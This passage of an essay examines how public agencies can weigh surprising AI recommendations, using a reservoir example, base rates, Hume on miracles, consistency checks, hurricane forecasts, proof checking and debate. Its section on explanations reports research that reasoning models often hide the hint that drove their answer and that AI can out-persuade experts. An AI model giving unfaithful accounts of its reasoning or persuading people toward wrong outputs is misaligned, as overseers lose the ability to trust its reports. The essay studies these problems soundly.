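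For the dry-season release, the authority has the system's 98% record and the engineers' judgement that the output looks absurd. It needs to know how likely an output is to be right when it looks absurd, which it cannot work out from the 98% figure alone.

Suppose that 20 of the system's last 1,000 outputs were wrong. At the time, 12 of the wrong outputs looked absurd to the engineers, and so did 8 of the 980 right ones. The system was right 98% of the time overall, but it was right in only 8 of the 20 outputs that looked absurd, or 40%. Of the other 980 outputs, which looked ordinary, 972 were right, or just over 99%.

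The drop is so large because, in this example, 60% of wrong outputs look absurd, compared with 0.8% of right ones, a ratio of more than 70 to 1. Based on the record, the odds that an output is right are 49 to 1 before anyone looks at it. If it looks absurd, the odds fall to 2 to 3.

The 12 and the 8 are assumptions, and the same 98% record is compatible with very different ones:

| Wrong outputs that look absurd (of 20) | Right outputs that look absurd (of 980) | Share of absurd-looking outputs that are right |
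|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80% |
| 12 | 8 | 40% |
| 18 | 2 | 10% |

In practice, the share of strange outputs that are right is hard to estimate. The authority would need to record, before the outcome was known, which outputs looked absurd, because people who have seen a flood tend to remember expecting one. It would also need to know whether the recommendations it rejected were right, but often nobody can tell what would have happened if the gates had opened. Strange outputs are also rare. Even if the authority had correctly classified all 20 of them as right or wrong, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share that are right would run from about 22% to 61%.

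The share of surprising outputs that are right also depends on who is judging them. A beginner at Go finds many good professional moves baffling, so his surprise is weaker evidence of a mistake than a professional's. The share can also change over time. If developers cut the system's errors from 20 to 5, of which 3 look absurd, and 8 right outputs still look absurd, 73% of the absurd-looking outputs are right. But as people learn from a good system, fewer of its right outputs look absurd to them. Hassabis's log quotes a Korean professional, Song Taegon, as saying that players had begun to rethink moves they used to consider bad. If the engineers learned enough that only 2 right outputs still looked absurd, while the system went on making 12 absurd-looking mistakes, the share would fall to 14%. A system's surprising outputs can therefore deserve less trust once people are familiar with it,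 even if its overall accuracy hasn't changed.

An insight here means a strange output that is right. Every insight is therefore strange by definition, but 12 of the 20 strange outputs in the example are mistakes, so a strange output has a 40% chance of being an insight. People who remember move 37 are prone to wrongly infer that strange outputs are insights because insights look strange.

An agency that reviewed every surprising output and approved the rest would also miss the 8 errors that looked ordinary, so it would catch at most 12 of the system's 20 errors.

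Whether the authority should open the gates also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Depending on that harm, a 40% chance that the system is right might be ample reason to act or far too little.

### Reliable witnesses and improbable events

Since the eighteenth century, philosophers have debated the very similar problem of whether to believe a reliable witness who reports something extremely improbable. In *Of Miracles* (1748), Hume holds that no testimony can establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event itself. If a witness told him that a dead man had come back to life, Hume would compare the probability that the witness was lying or mistaken with the probability that the event took place, and reject whichever was less likely.

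Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, credits this rule with anticipating modern warnings against the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is when judging evidence for it. He imagines a medical test that gives the correct result 99.9% of the time, for a condition that affects one person in a million. A patient who tests positive has only a 1 in 1,002 chance of having the condition, because false alarms vastly outnumber real cases, yet most people would expect the patient to have it. Engineers who believed the strange recommendation simply because the system is 98% accurate would make a similar mistake.

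Millican also shows that Hume's rule is too strict. In 1967 a 100-to-1 outsider called Foinavon won the Grand National, a British horse race, after a pile-up at the 23rd fence stopped all the leading horses. If 5% of such radio reports contain a mistake, a mistake was far more likely in advance than this horse winning in this way. Listeners were still right to believe the announcer, because a mistaken report was very unlikely to contain this exact story. Millican therefore replaces the general error rate with the probability of this particular report if the event had not happened.

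Earman (2000), in *Hume's Abject Failure*, is much harsher on Hume, but his examples support the same point. Drawing on Richard Price and Pierre-Simon Laplace, early writers on probability, he considers a witness who is wrong one time in ten. She watches a lottery with 1,000 numbers and reports that number 79 has won. If her mistakes are spread evenly over the other numbers, her report is 90% likely to be true, however many numbers there are. She then sees a ball drawn from an urn containing 999 black balls and one white one, and reports that it is white. This event is just as improbable, but her report now has only a 1 in 112 chance of being true. Whenever she misjudges a black ball she reports white, whereas a mistake about the lottery would rarely lead her to report 79.

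Laplace adds a witness who has bet on number 79. If she names 79 in one out of nine of her false reports, then when she reports that 79 won, the chance that she is right falls from 90% to 7.5%. Her overall error rate is the same, but her errors now favour a particular answer.

A random fault in a planning system could produce thousands of different water-release schedules, so it would seldom produce the one the system recommended. But a broken gauge that always shows a full reservoir could lead to the same mistaken release every time. The engineers therefore need to know both how often the system is wrong and how likely it would be to recommend this release if the release were a mistake. The detail in a recommendation is a good reason to believe it only if the system's faults would not tend to produce those same details.

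Earman also rejects the idea that some events are too improbable for any evidence to establish. In cases like the urn, any fallible witness can tell a story too improbable to believe on her word alone. A more reliable witness could still make that story credible, because a low enough error rate can overcome any improbability short of impossibility. So a system's record would have to be perfect to justify believing everything it produces, but a sufficiently reliable system could make any given output credible, however odd.

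Earman discusses an 1838 argument by the mathematician Charles Babbage that enough independent witnesses can make even a miracle credible. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, and each witness is nine times as likely to report it if it happened as if it didn't. Reports from seven independent witnesses are enough to make it about 83% likely that the event happened. But if all seven are repeating a single story, they count as one witness, and the chance is only about 9 in a million.

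Millican replies that the witnesses must be independent and the person judging their reports must know that they are. In religious cases, collusion or a shared delusion is usually a better explanation than a miracle. The same caution applies to an authority that asks seven AI systems about the reservoir. If their developers used similar training data, or all seven systems rely on the same gauge, their agreement adds much less evidence than seven independent answers would.

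Hume's essay also contains an example of mistaken disbelief. An Indian prince refused to believe the first reports of frost because he had never seen water turn solid. Hume thinks the prince reasoned well and was right to demand strong testimony. But Hume adds in a note that frost was outside the prince's experience, not contrary to it, since the prince had never been anywhere cold enough for water to freeze.

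The engineers can use that distinction. If they have seen several reservoirs run dry after early releases in similar conditions, the recommendation goes against their experience. But if the sensors record conditions that nobody in the valley has seen before, the engineers' sense of what is absurd is much less reliable, as the prince's was.

The opposite fallacy is to think that whatever people cannot understand must be wrong. The prince would have committed it if he had gone further and ruled out frost because he could not imagine it. In the reservoir example, an authority that reasoned this way would reject all 20 absurd-looking outputs, including the 8 that were right. The engineers may also be unable to explain many of the system's routine recommendations, which don't look wrong and are nearly always right.

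### Splitting a restaurant bill

In the philosopher David Christensen's best-known example of disagreement, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other calculates $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed in the past, they were right equally often. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that each friend should treat the two answers as about equally likely. The disagreement formula gives the same result, since equal reliabilities produce odds of 1 to 1.

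Christensen then changes the example so that the friend announces $450, which is more than the whole bill. He thinks the other diner can now keep almost all her confidence in $43, because one person's share cannot exceed the total, and that check is far more reliable than mental arithmetic. The improbability of $450 would not be enough by itself. In another of his examples, a friend adds up the numbers on a lottery ticket and says that it has won, which had only one chance in a million. The ticket's owner got a different answer from the same sum, but Christensen thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the friend's answer just because winning is so unlikely.

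The engineers therefore have to decide which example their case resembles. If the system recommended releasing more water than the reservoir holds, they could reject the output at once, because it would be as impossible as a $450 share. Releasing a third of the water only breaks the rule of thumb that people save water before a drought. That rule is usually sensible, but it has exceptions, such as when a dam wall may fail unless somebody lowers the water level.

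These judgements rest on a principle that Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, calls Independence. Someone deciding how seriously to take a disagreement should not rely on the reasoning that led to her own side of it. An engineer who argues that the system must have malfunctioned because the release is wrong is assuming the point in dispute. She would have an independent reason to doubt the system if she found that an upstream gauge had stopped working on Tuesday.

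Independence still allows the engineers to treat the fact that an output looks strange as evidence. Christensen distinguishes using a piece of reasoning from using facts about how reliable that kind of reasoning is. If 60% of the outputs that looked absurd to the engineers in the authority's records were wrong, the engineers can use that figure without assuming that they are right about this release.

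Thomas Kelly objects that this approach can throw away good evidence. If one person has judged the evidence correctly and an equally reliable colleague has misjudged it, meeting in the middle seems to treat good and bad reasoning alike. Christensen replies that the colleague's view is real evidence even when it is misleading, and that the original evidence gives the person who misjudged it a further reason to change her mind. That answers the charge of treating the two alike, but engineers who have read the data correctly may still be right to lose some confidence and end up further from the truth.

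Careful checking can justify more confidence in one's own answer. In another version of the restaurant example, the diner works out the bill on paper, checks it several times with a calculator and keeps getting $43. Her friend seems to have been just as careful but reports $45. An ordinary slip by either person is now very unlikely, which leaves unusual explanations such as a joke or a bout of confusion. The diner can rule out most of these for herself but not for her friend, so she can reasonably stay confident in $43. Engineers who have checked their own work many times have a similar advantage, because they know what they did but may not know whether somebody has tampered with the system's data.

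But the engineers' position differs from the diner's. Both friends can see the same bill, so one of them must have made a mistake. The planning system may be using readings that no engineer has looked at, so the engineers could have reasoned perfectly from what they had and still be wrong about the release.

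## How can people test an output they do not understand?

People can test a system's output without following its reasoning. A test is useful if right outputs pass it more often than wrong ones. In the earlier example, 40% of the outputs that looked absurd to the engineers were right, or odds of 2 to 3. If 90% of the right ones and only 30% of the wrong ones would pass a further test, a pass triples the odds to 2 to 1, and the engineers should be 67% confident in the release. If right and wrong outputs pass equally often, a pass should not change the engineers' confidence, however demanding the test looks.

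### Do the answers fit together?

An easy first test is to ask the system several related questions and check whether the answers could all be true. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) develops this method for systems whose individual decisions people cannot judge right or wrong. Suppose a forecasting system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. Argentina cannot win without getting through the group stage, so at least one of those numbers is wrong, and a person can see this without knowing how good the team is.

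The tester starts with a rule of the form "if P(x₁, x₂, …), then Q(y₁, y₂, …)", where the *x*'s are inputs, the *y*'s are their true answers, and P and Q are relations a person can check. The tester then gives the system inputs that satisfy P and looks for outputs that break Q.

Chess suits the method because the best programs play far better than any person and the game has many such rules. For example, who is winning cannot change when a player makes the only legal move, or when someone rotates a board that has no pawns and no castling left. Fluri and colleagues ran these checks on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays above human level and scores each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating or mirroring the board changed the score by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of 200,000 positions without pawns. Making a forced move did so in about 0.01% of 400,000 positions from recorded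 games.

These failures are rare, but some are blatant. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White go for checkmate. Giving the program eight times as much search made it stronger and cut the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, but did not eliminate them.

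The same researchers tested two OpenAI language models of the time, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on questions about the future. They measured each inconsistency on a scale from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong.

| Check | What a consistent forecaster does | Strong failures, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong failures, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Gives an event and its opposite chances that add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
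| Paraphrasing | Gives the same answer when someone rewords the question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Never forecasts, for example, that a world record will get worse | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | Gives chances of A, of B, of A given B and of B given A that fit together | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The tests also found failures in legal decisions. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 real suspects, along with altered versions that were plainly better or worse. For 78 of the suspects, or 5%, the model refused bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one. They also tested a smaller model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely mattered, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its findings of no violation. Both language models are well out of date, so these rates are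 weak evidence about the systems governments are buying in 2026, though the method works just as well on newer models.

A failed check proves that the system has made a mistake, but it doesn't show which answer is wrong. The reservoir's engineers might enter the same readings in litres instead of cubic metres, get a different plan and still not know which plan is wrong.

Passing a check proves much less than failing one. If the planning system relies on a gauge stuck at "full", it will recommend the same mistaken release whatever units are used. A bail program that refused everybody would pass the check that a worse record is never treated more kindly than a better one. Doing better on one check may not mean doing better on others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, its strong negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its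 paraphrasing failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A developer who knows which checks an agency will run could end up with a system that passes those and few others. Deliberate searching found up to nine times more large failures in Leela than random sampling, so a clean result from a short random test gives little reassurance.

Public bodies can use consistency checks widely because nobody has to know the right answer. An agency that cannot say how many hours of home care a person should get can still require that the hours not fall when the person's condition worsens and nothing else changes. It can run thousands of such comparisons before using the system on a real case. But a system designed to save money at the expense of need could pass them all by consistently giving people too few hours.

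### Who does better on the same cases?

If the correct answer eventually becomes known, an agency can compare the system's record with that of its own experts. The US National Hurricane Center is especially well placed to do this because it issues a new forecast for each storm every six hours, looking up to five days ahead, and then sees where the storm goes.

Its forecasters first used AI models in their daily work in 2025, including one from Google DeepMind. Older models solve the physical equations of the atmosphere. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, told Michigan Public (2025) that the AI models use no physics and instead find patterns in past weather in "very subtle ways that a person could not extract on their own". Forecasters therefore had to decide how far to trust a system when they could not follow how it reached its predictions.

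The centre's own assessment, *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), compares models only at times when forecasts from all of them were available. Some storms are much harder to predict than others, so a model that ran only on easy ones would otherwise look better than it is. The figures below are average errors in the predicted position of Atlantic storms.

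| Time ahead | Official forecast (nautical miles) | Google DeepMind (nautical miles) | Forecasts compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 170 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 135 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 103 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 78 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 59 |

The AI model's average error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's three days ahead, but slightly larger five days ahead. Its lead in predicting storm tracks has lasted so far. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that Google's model was again the most accurate across the Atlantic and Pacific up to 6 September.

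Google's model's record on a storm's path is a poor guide to its record on the storm's strength. In the Atlantic, the official forecasts of wind speed were better one, four and five days ahead, and Google's were better at two. In the eastern Pacific, Google's model had an average track error of 87 nautical miles at five days, against 112 for the official forecast, but the official forecast of strength was better at every range. The contrast was sharper for the European weather centre's AI model, which did exceptionally well on tracks but showed "basically" no skill on strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). An agency that checked only the tracks would not have found this weakness.

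These numbers have some weaknesses. The 59 five-day forecasts come from no more than eleven named storms, and two forecasts of the same storm made six hours apart are likely to have similar errors, so the sample amounts to fewer than 59 independent tests. The comparison leaves out the season's first two Atlantic storms because Google's model was not yet available. The centre was also already using AI models in its work, so some of the official forecast's accuracy may have come from the model it was being compared with.

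The averages also mix routine forecasts with difficult ones, whereas the reservoir authority wants to know how reliable the model is in an unusual case. Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, is closer to that case. The winds that steer a storm were weak, and the models disagreed widely about its path. Slides from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, rate Google's model as comparable to or slightly better than the official forecast and considerably better than every other individual model. Melissa is only one storm, so a better test would collect every case in which the AI model and the forecasters were far apart, and count how often each was closer to what happened.

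Agencies can do the same for hospital demand, traffic or river levels. They can start before giving a system any role, by recording its outputs while people keep making the decisions. The method works less well when the decision changes what happens next, as it does at the reservoir. Fluri and colleagues point out that nobody can check a prediction that a suspect will reoffend if the suspect is in jail. A bail system's record therefore lacks outcomes for the people whose detention most needs justifying.

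### Can people learn the insight?

Another possibility is to identify concepts the system uses and teach them to people. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. The study tested whether AlphaZero used concepts that human players lacked, like those people saw in AlphaGo's move 37, and whether the world's best players could learn them.

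AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers, and its search compares possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation AlphaZero preferred and several that it rated lower. They then looked for a vector *v*, a set of weights on those numbers, that gave the preferred line the higher total at every step:

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

Here *z*⁺ stands for the network's numbers at one step of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ for its numbers at the same step of an inferior one. Many vectors satisfy this condition, so the method picks the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero. Each vector chosen this way may represent a concept, meaning something that AlphaZero's plan was increasing or preserving.

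The researchers tried to teach each candidate concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by showing it example positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because positions from human games could account for those concepts as well as positions from AlphaZero's games could. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates remained.

In one example, most strong players would press an attack on a weakened king. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back and began shifting its pieces to the other side of the board. This slow plan relieved the pressure on the king, but it was the only one that kept the advantage.

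Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each tried to solve puzzles from three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The four solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. All of them improved, though one went from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12 and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. The players did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

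Schut and colleagues reasonably call this a proof of concept. They tested only four players, and all four had the lesson, so there was no untaught group to compare them with. The lesson may also have just prompted them to look for strange moves, although world champions already do that.

The experiment is limited as a test of truth because it counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. It shows that people can learn to predict the program, but we have reason to think the program's moves are good only because it wins games. If the reservoir's engineers studied a hundred of the planning system's recommendations, they could learn its recurring mistakes as thoroughly as the things it does well.

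If people can learn an idea from a few examples of a system's outputs and then apply it to new cases, the outputs follow a pattern and are not random glitches. The pattern might still be a systematic fault, such as releasing water whenever one particular gauge sticks. To tell a sound idea from a fault, an agency would have to check whether people who have learned the idea then do better on some measure that doesn't come from the system. For example, doctors who have learned a new warning sign from an AI should catch more disease if the sign is real.

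If experts fail to learn a concept, that does not prove the AI made a mistake either. Five of the concepts brought the grandmasters no improvement, even though all 13 had passed the same filters. Teaching also requires a lot of expert time and many similar cases. It could work for tax inspections or medical triage, where officials face the same kind of decision every week, but not for a single release that must happen before the season starts.

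### When can a proof settle the matter?

Mathematics is a field in which people can test a strange result properly. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claims to have proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and to have answered a question about operator algebras that has been open since the 1940s.

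Mathematicians would normally take months or years to check claims of this size. A computer can check some of the proofs much faster because they are written in Lean, a language in which an author states every definition and step precisely enough for a program to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. The check doesn't depend on whether the idea seems plausible or on whether the reader knows how the model came up with it.

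OpenAI had already done this for a smaller set of results in August. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* came with a Lean proof of each result, written by the model. In Lean, authors can write "sorry" to skip a step they haven't proved, and Quartz (2026) reports that none of the ten proofs uses it.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in the October release had a Lean version. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised another fourteen. A program that checks every step will catch a wrong sign that even a good mathematician can miss. IBTimes Australia adds that the independent group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

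OpenAI's earlier attempts also show that confidence is unreliable without such a check. In February 2026 it published answers to First Proof, a set of ten research problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the correctness of such work is hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI concluded that at least five of the ten proofs were probably right, but with help from experts it gave up on one that it had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

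A Lean check does not show that a result is new or important. Scientific American describes a result from OpenAI's Astra model whose key step turned out to combine ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The check also does not show that the statement in Lean is the one people care about. If somebody writes a definition slightly wrong, the program may confirm a correct proof of a different theorem.

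That last gap is very large in public decisions. A program could verify that the reservoir plan keeps the water below a certain level for every inflow within a stated range, but not that next season's rain will keep inflows within that range, that the gauges work or that the level is a sensible limit. Still, parts of many official decisions can be checked exactly. A computer can confirm that a hospital rota never gives a nurse two shifts at once, or that a benefit payment follows the written formula, even if nobody understands how the system reached its answer. Agencies that ask for outputs in a form that allows such checks get a good test with very little effort.

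### Do other systems agree?

A second system may catch a mistake that people would miss. Hurricane forecasters have relied on this for years by combining several models into a consensus forecast. When one model puts the storm too far east and another too far west, the errors partly cancel. In the 2025 Atlantic figures from Cangialosi and colleagues, three consensus forecasts had average track errors of 52 to 60 nautical miles two days ahead. They did better than every individual model in the comparison except Google's. The next best individual model had an average error of 65 nautical miles.

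Google's error was 41, so this single model also beat all three combinations. Identical forecasts have identical errors, so all of Google's advantage came from cases in which its forecast differed from the others. A forecaster who followed the consensus whenever the AI model disagreed with it would have made worse predictions on average. Disagreement with other systems is a reason to examine an output more closely, but a system may also disagree because it is more accurate.

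Agreement between systems can also mislead, because they share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of benchmark results, two language models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies. A simple formula that uses satellite images of the reservoir could therefore be a better check on the planning system than five advanced models that all use the same gauge.

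Structured debate is meant to make a second AI system more useful by having it argue against the first. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two systems argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that defending a lie is harder than exposing one. The judge would have to understand only the particular point on which the debaters end up disagreeing, not the whole problem.

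*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate helps judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges who followed a debate chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the debate nor the story. When language models judged, the figures were 76% and 48%. Debaters could quote from the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine, so judges could rely on at least some of the evidence.

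Later results were more mixed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the judge and debaters had the same information, as in mathematics or logic questions, debate sometimes helped. These experiments used models much weaker than those of 2026 and questions with known answers, which a government seldom has.

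The reservoir authority is in a more promising position because the system has read data that the engineers haven't. The authority could have one system argue for the release and another argue against it, and require both to cite specific readings that the engineers can inspect. This would take hours instead of months, and the engineers could do it before opening a gate. But the debate could miss an error that both systems share. If both accept the reading from the broken gauge, they will argue about how much water to release without disputing whether the reservoir is full.

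### Trying it on a small scale

An agency can sometimes test a strange recommendation by trying it on a small scale. Suppose the system that schedules appointments at a benefits office recommends phoning claimants at seven in the morning, and the staff expect this to annoy people and achieve nothing. The office can take a small group of claimants, phone a randomly chosen half at seven and the rest at the usual time, and compare how many turn up. The staff can then find out whether early calls work without knowing why. The choice should be random because the staff might otherwise phone the most reliable claimants early and credit the system with the result.

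A trial can be too small to detect a real effect. If 20% of claimants currently miss their appointments, and the office wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%, it needs about 900 people in each group. Rare harms are even harder to detect. If a trial of 100 people produces no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. A system with that rate would harm 3,000 people if the government used it on 100,000.

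The reservoir authority could release 2% of the water and watch the gauges. This would be a good way to find a broken gauge, which might still show a full reservoir afterwards. It would be a much weaker test of whether releasing a third of the water is wise. The danger to a dam wall can depend on the water passing a certain height, in which case a small release does nothing. The authority also can't try both plans and compare the results, because it has only one valley.

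Agencies also need to ask whether a trial is reversible for the people it affects. If a trial cuts a woman's home care for a month, the agency can restore her hours afterwards, but she will still have had less care for that month. Traffic signals, reminder letters and the order in which inspectors visit restaurants are much better suited to trials, because a bad result does little harm to each person and the agency finds out quickly. Even then, a trial only measures effects. The benefits office would learn how many more people turned up, but it would still have to decide whether the increase justified waking everybody at seven.

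### Why a convincing explanation is weak evidence

A capable system can give a good explanation whether its output is right or wrong, so asking for its reasons, as most people would do first, may not help to test the output. Suppose the explanations convince the engineers for 90% of the right outputs and 90% of the wrong ones. An engineer who put the chance that the strange release is right at 40% should then keep it at 40% after finding the explanation convincing. A public body may still owe the system's reasons to the people it affects, but that is a separate matter from whether those reasons help to show that the output is right.

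An argument's persuasiveness is a less reliable sign that it is sound when it comes from an AI system than when it comes from a human colleague, because people often find it hard to make a bad case sound good. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Engineers assessing a dam have more information to judge by than someone deciding whether to give to charity, so they are probably harder to persuade. But a system that can argue better than a debating champion for whichever side it is on could still make a bad case sound good to them.

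The stated reasons may also not be the ones that produced the output. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models were given multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint caused a model to switch to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, the models gave a different justification for the answer. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so readers could not treat a longer explanation as a more honest one.

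Both models date from early 2025, and those rates may not hold for current ones. The experiment also depended on the researchers knowing the real cause, because they had planted it. An agency reviewing a real recommendation usually doesn't know what caused it. If a broken gauge caused the planning system to recommend the release, the system's explanation might instead describe heavy snow in the mountains. Engineers who confirmed the snow would then feel reassured about the recommendation, even though the snow had not caused it.

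They would be partly right to feel reassured, though, because heavy snow is a reason to make room in the reservoir, whatever caused the output. An explanation is therefore most useful as a list of claims to check. If the system's explanation is that water is seeping under the east end of the dam, somebody can measure the seepage. Finding it would strongly support the release, even if the system had actually been responding to something else. If the explanation contains nothing anyone can check, the engineers have only its fluency to go on, and wrong answers can be just as fluent as right ones.

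### Which tests suit which decisions?

Engineers can use almost all of these tests on traffic signals, because results come within days, changes can be undone, and most people agree on what counts as a traffic jam. Far fewer of the tests work for a large, one-off release of water. The table shows how each test depends on the speed of feedback, whether the agency can undo the decision, and whether the question is one of fact or of value.

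| Test | Fast or slow feedback | Reversible or irreversible | Factual or value-laden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | Either, since they need no outcomes | Either, since they come before any action | Reveal errors of fact; on values, reveal only incoherence |
| Record on matched cases | Fast; slow feedback can take years to build a record | Either, if there are enough similar past cases | Factual, or value-laden where people agree on what counts as success |
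| Teaching the insight to people | Fast, to confirm that what people learned is true | Either, but too slow for an urgent one-off decision | Factual; on values, may only spread the system's priorities |
| Proof checking | Either | Either | Only what follows from stated rules and assumptions, not the choice of them |
| Independent systems and debate | Either, though fast feedback helps to expose shared errors | Either, since they come before any action | Best on facts that the judge can inspect; on values, can set out the arguments but not settle them |
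| Small trials | Fast | Reversible, including for the people in the trial | Measure effects, not whether the effects are worth having |

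## Can a surprising moral verdict be an insight?

The valley's engineers can test the planning system's predictions about the rain and the dam, but they can't determine by testing how much of a harvest is worth giving up to make a flood less likely. If the water release it recommends looks wrong, the authority first has to find out whether it disagrees with the system's predictions or the system's values.

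### Predicting a risk and deciding what to do about it

Suppose a bail tool estimates that a defendant has a 30% chance of being arrested again before trial. A court can check the tool's accuracy by seeing whether about 30 of every 100 released defendants with that score are arrested again. But nothing that happens later can show whether a 30% risk is enough to justify jail. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call the choice of threshold "a normative rather than an empirical matter".

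Two judges could accept the 30% figure and still disagree. If they release 100 such defendants, about 30 will be arrested again. If they jail all 100, they prevent those offences by locking up 70 people who would have stayed out of trouble. Let *C* be how bad an offence is, *D* how bad it is to jail someone until trial, and *p* the chance of an offence. Releasing the defendant does *pC* of harm on average and jailing him does *D*, so jail does less harm when

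*p* > *D*/*C*

A judge who thinks an offence is five times as bad as the detention would jail anyone with a risk above 20%, while one who thinks it is twice as bad would set the threshold at 50%. The formula also rests on the moral assumption that jailing someone who would have offended is as bad as jailing someone who wouldn't. If only the detention of harmless people counts as a harm, the threshold becomes *D*/(*C* + *D*), and the two judges' figures fall to about 17% and 33%. Some people reject the whole calculation because they think it is wrong to jail anyone for something he might do.

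Value choices also affect the prediction. Somebody has to decide whether the tool should predict arrests, convictions or missed court dates, and arrests depend partly on where the police patrol. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a conflict between two measures of fairness. One requires that people labeled high-risk reoffend at the same rate in every group, and the other requires that the tool's error rates be the same in every group. If the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot satisfy both, and a court cannot decide which to prefer by collecting more data.

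A court that receives a surprising recommendation should therefore ask for the risk estimate and the threshold separately. Suppose a new system recommends releasing nearly everyone. If it predicts far fewer offences than the judges do, the court can compare the system's past predictions with what happened, allowing for the fact that nobody can observe whether people kept in jail would have offended if released. If the system's predictions match the judges' and it still recommends release, the disagreement is about the threshold, which is a question of values.

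### How a liver score ranked patients by age

Officials can make a value choice without noticing it, especially when it is hidden in a technical calculation. In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation in the UK, began offering many donated livers through a national scheme. For most adults on the waiting list, its Transplant Benefit Score estimates how much longer a patient would live with a particular liver than without a transplant. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* describes this as helping to place the organ with the patient "most likely to benefit from it", which makes a value choice sound like a medical finding.

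Who benefits most from a liver transplant depends on what counts as a benefit. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that the health service considered three goals, each of which would favour different patients: giving livers to the sickest, to those who would live longest after a transplant, or to those who would gain the most extra life from one. It chose the third. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, a review article, reports that in a simulation this approach reduced deaths on the waiting list and maximised the years of life gained. The simulation could show which goals a system would meet, but the health service still had to decide which goals mattered.

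The calculation also looked only five years ahead. Two invented patients show why that matters so much:

| Patient | Years of life without a transplant | Years of life with a transplant | Total gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3 | 35 | 32 | 2 |
| Aged 65 | 1 | 12 | 11 | 4 |

The younger patient gains almost three times as many years, but the older one gets the liver.

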